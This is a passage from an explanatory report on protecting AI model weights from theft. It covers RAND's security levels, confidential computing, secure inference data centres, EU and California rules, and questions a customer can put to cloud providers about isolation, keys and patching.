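The company with the private 16-gigabyte model has more to lose, because the model is its whole product and a thief can copy it in about two minutes. If the company has capable engineers, it should run the model in a cloud account that it uses for nothing else. Very few employees should be able to deploy anything there, only a gateway should be reachable from the internet, and the serving program should accept only the kinds of input the product needs. A company without such engineers would do better to rent a dedicated cluster from a provider and use its own encryption keys.

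The likely thieves are criminals, competitors and disgruntled employees, the attackers that define SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls for this level, covering 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND intends organisations to introduce the controls in stages over six to twelve months, but this goal may be optimistic for a small company.

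RAND adapted its 262 controls from NIST's general security catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. RAND's summary does not sort them by type of hosting, but several controls in the original catalogue apply directly to shared infrastructure. One requires a system to prevent information from passing between users through shared resources, such as memory that one program has just released to another. Another requires a separate execution space for each running process. A third requires an organisation to check that outside services meet its security requirements. A customer can ask a provider how it meets these three before seeing RAND's versions.

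Some of the company's customers may insist on running the model on their own premises. NVIDIA proposes a design in which the model's owner keeps exclusive control of the weights through confidential computing, while the customer controls the inputs, where the answers go and what the system may log. But the customer also has unlimited physical access to the machine, which attacks like *TEE.fail* require. The company should offer this arrangement only to customers it could sue, and preferably with a version of the model whose loss it could survive.

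### How highly do experts rate confidential computing?

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts which projects would do most for AI security. Developing confidential computing that is ready for everyday use came fourth in importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of the 20 shortlisted projects.

The researchers used five interviews to draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Before averaging the ratings, the researchers converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Confidential computing averaged 42.7. The top project, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, averaged 46.9.

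The conversion makes the exact rank sensitive to a single rating. The average includes at most 14 ratings, so if one expert had given a 4 instead of a 5, the average would have fallen by at least 6.4 points (90/14), and confidential computing would have dropped from fourth place to eighth or lower. Still, the experts broadly agreed that confidential computing matters, since their original ratings varied less for it than for any other project on the shortlist.

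Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts of the same kind. The team then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Confidential computing scored 0.02, while the top-scoring project, a public library of security guidance, scored 2.29. The formula gives lower scores to projects that are difficult or in crowded fields, and chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers are all working on confidential computing. Its low score suggests that another development project would add little for the effort. The score doesn't measure how much a customer would gain by turning on confidential computing where a cloud company already sells it.

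The panel was small, and the organisers recruited its members through their professional networks. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, which helped Anthropic write its report on confidential inference. But the workshop participants did the scoring, and the paper discloses the company's commercial interests at length.

Gekker and colleagues also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Companies struggle to manage keys on a large scale, to fit attestation into routine software updates and to investigate incidents inside machines they cannot inspect. Key management is a small problem for a company with one model on a few servers, but investigating incidents is still difficult.

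### A frontier model

A frontier developer has to expect attacks by states as well as by criminals and insiders. On 4 August 2026, RAND published a design for secure inference data centres, which only run trained models, to defend against the strongest attackers. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, hardware links that can carry data in only one direction. RAND also calls for mathematical proof that the rules for exchanging data between the parts work as specified.

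A building that hosts a model for users needs at least one link for incoming prompts and one for outgoing answers. An intruder who sends commands through the incoming link gets no reply through it but could still hide weights in the answers, so the outgoing link needs a limit on how much data can leave through it.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same work. Comer and Young started from the losses the facility had to prevent and removed every step and feature it could do without. This left a special-purpose system with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. Its users have to accept delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

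These limits rule out most of what frontier developers now sell. A model in such a building could not browse the web or work in a customer's systems, and the developer could not update its software every week. Fixed software also makes a flaw like the one in vLLM harder to repair, though a system with so few features should have fewer flaws. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

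In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but it now says operators can build these centres with proven technology. The new design is meant to reach SL5 by giving up functions that other data centres provide. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the claim has yet to be tested in a working building. The design protects only trained models. A developer would still need to secure the systems where it trains them, and Thiergart and colleagues argue that frontier development needs standards that allow for productivity and frequent updates.

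A secure facility keeps a model's weights secret only if every other copy is equally safe. If a developer ran the same model in an SL5 facility for the government and in ordinary data centres for everyone else, a thief would target the ordinary ones. The SL5 facility would still protect the government's prompts and make the government's copy of the model harder to tamper with. To protect the weights as well, the developer would have to keep that model out of its commercial service.

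Commercial frontier models will therefore stay in the developers' own serving stacks for now, with SL3 as a sensible minimum at every site. Developers should use as few hosts as demand allows, but they have been using more. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic runs its models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips, and claims that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. If so, a developer that required it everywhere would have to give up some of its computing capacity.

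### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

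Developers that sign the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to naming the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and to choosing protections that match. They must also report serious incidents to regulators quickly, for example within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

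California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

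Both sets of rules put the duty on the developer, and neither has separate requirements for shared hosting or requires a particular RAND security level. If Amazon or Google runs the machines, the developer has to pass its obligations on to that company by contract.

A hospital's adapter and a company's 16-gigabyte model are far too small for these rules, but other laws apply to them. Health-privacy law covers the patient records the hospital uses. Trade-secret law may help the company against a thief, but it generally protects only information the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so a model on an open server might not qualify.

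NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, is the official text that deals most directly with shared hosting. It examines the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, it treats security in a multi-tenant building as a responsibility shared by the operator, tenants and model owners, but addresses most of the detail to operators. The guidance is voluntary, though earlier NIST publications have become conditions of US government contracts. NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026, so the final version may differ.

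### Questions for a provider

Since the law leaves shared hosting largely to contracts, a customer has to find out for itself what a provider does. General assurances about encryption and isolation are of little use, because several of the broken platforms could have given them honestly. These questions ask for facts that a provider should have on record:

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
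|---|---|
| Which parts are ours alone: the GPU, the machine, the cluster or the account? | A list of the systems that still serve several customers |
| What can the credentials on a worker machine open? | Access to one customer's files only, and a test that confirms it |
| Where is each copy of our weights? | Registries, local disks and backups, with a deletion time for each |
| Who can use the decryption key? | The customer's own key system, with a record of every use |
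| When can your staff enter our machines? | Approval for each visit, and an end time |
| Are our weights protected while the model runs? | The machines covered today, and the chips that the key broker accepts |
| When did you install the fixes for CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2026-22778? | Two dates, or proof that the flaw did not apply |
| Who has tried to break your isolation, and where did they fail? | The testers, the dates and the systems they attacked |
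| How much data can leave the machines with our weights before somebody investigates? | One limit for all the machines together |
| How soon will you tell us about a break-in? | A deadline in the contract, and how long you keep the logs |

Customers should check which of a provider's promised protections already work. In October 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, announced six layers of protection under the name "Zero Trust AI Framework". Customers can encrypt stored data with keys from their own systems and approve each visit by CoreWeave's staff. The layer that would protect weights while a model runs was still a plan, starting with selected machines that customers rent whole. A customer who asked only whether CoreWeave offered encryption could therefore have missed that the weights would still be readable in GPU memory.

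Small customers often cannot negotiate any of this, but they can compare written answers from several providers. Providers will find the question about past fixes the hardest to answer with general assurances, and customers can check the dates they give against public advisories. If a provider took three months to install the toolkit patch, its customers' models were open to a published attack for all that time.
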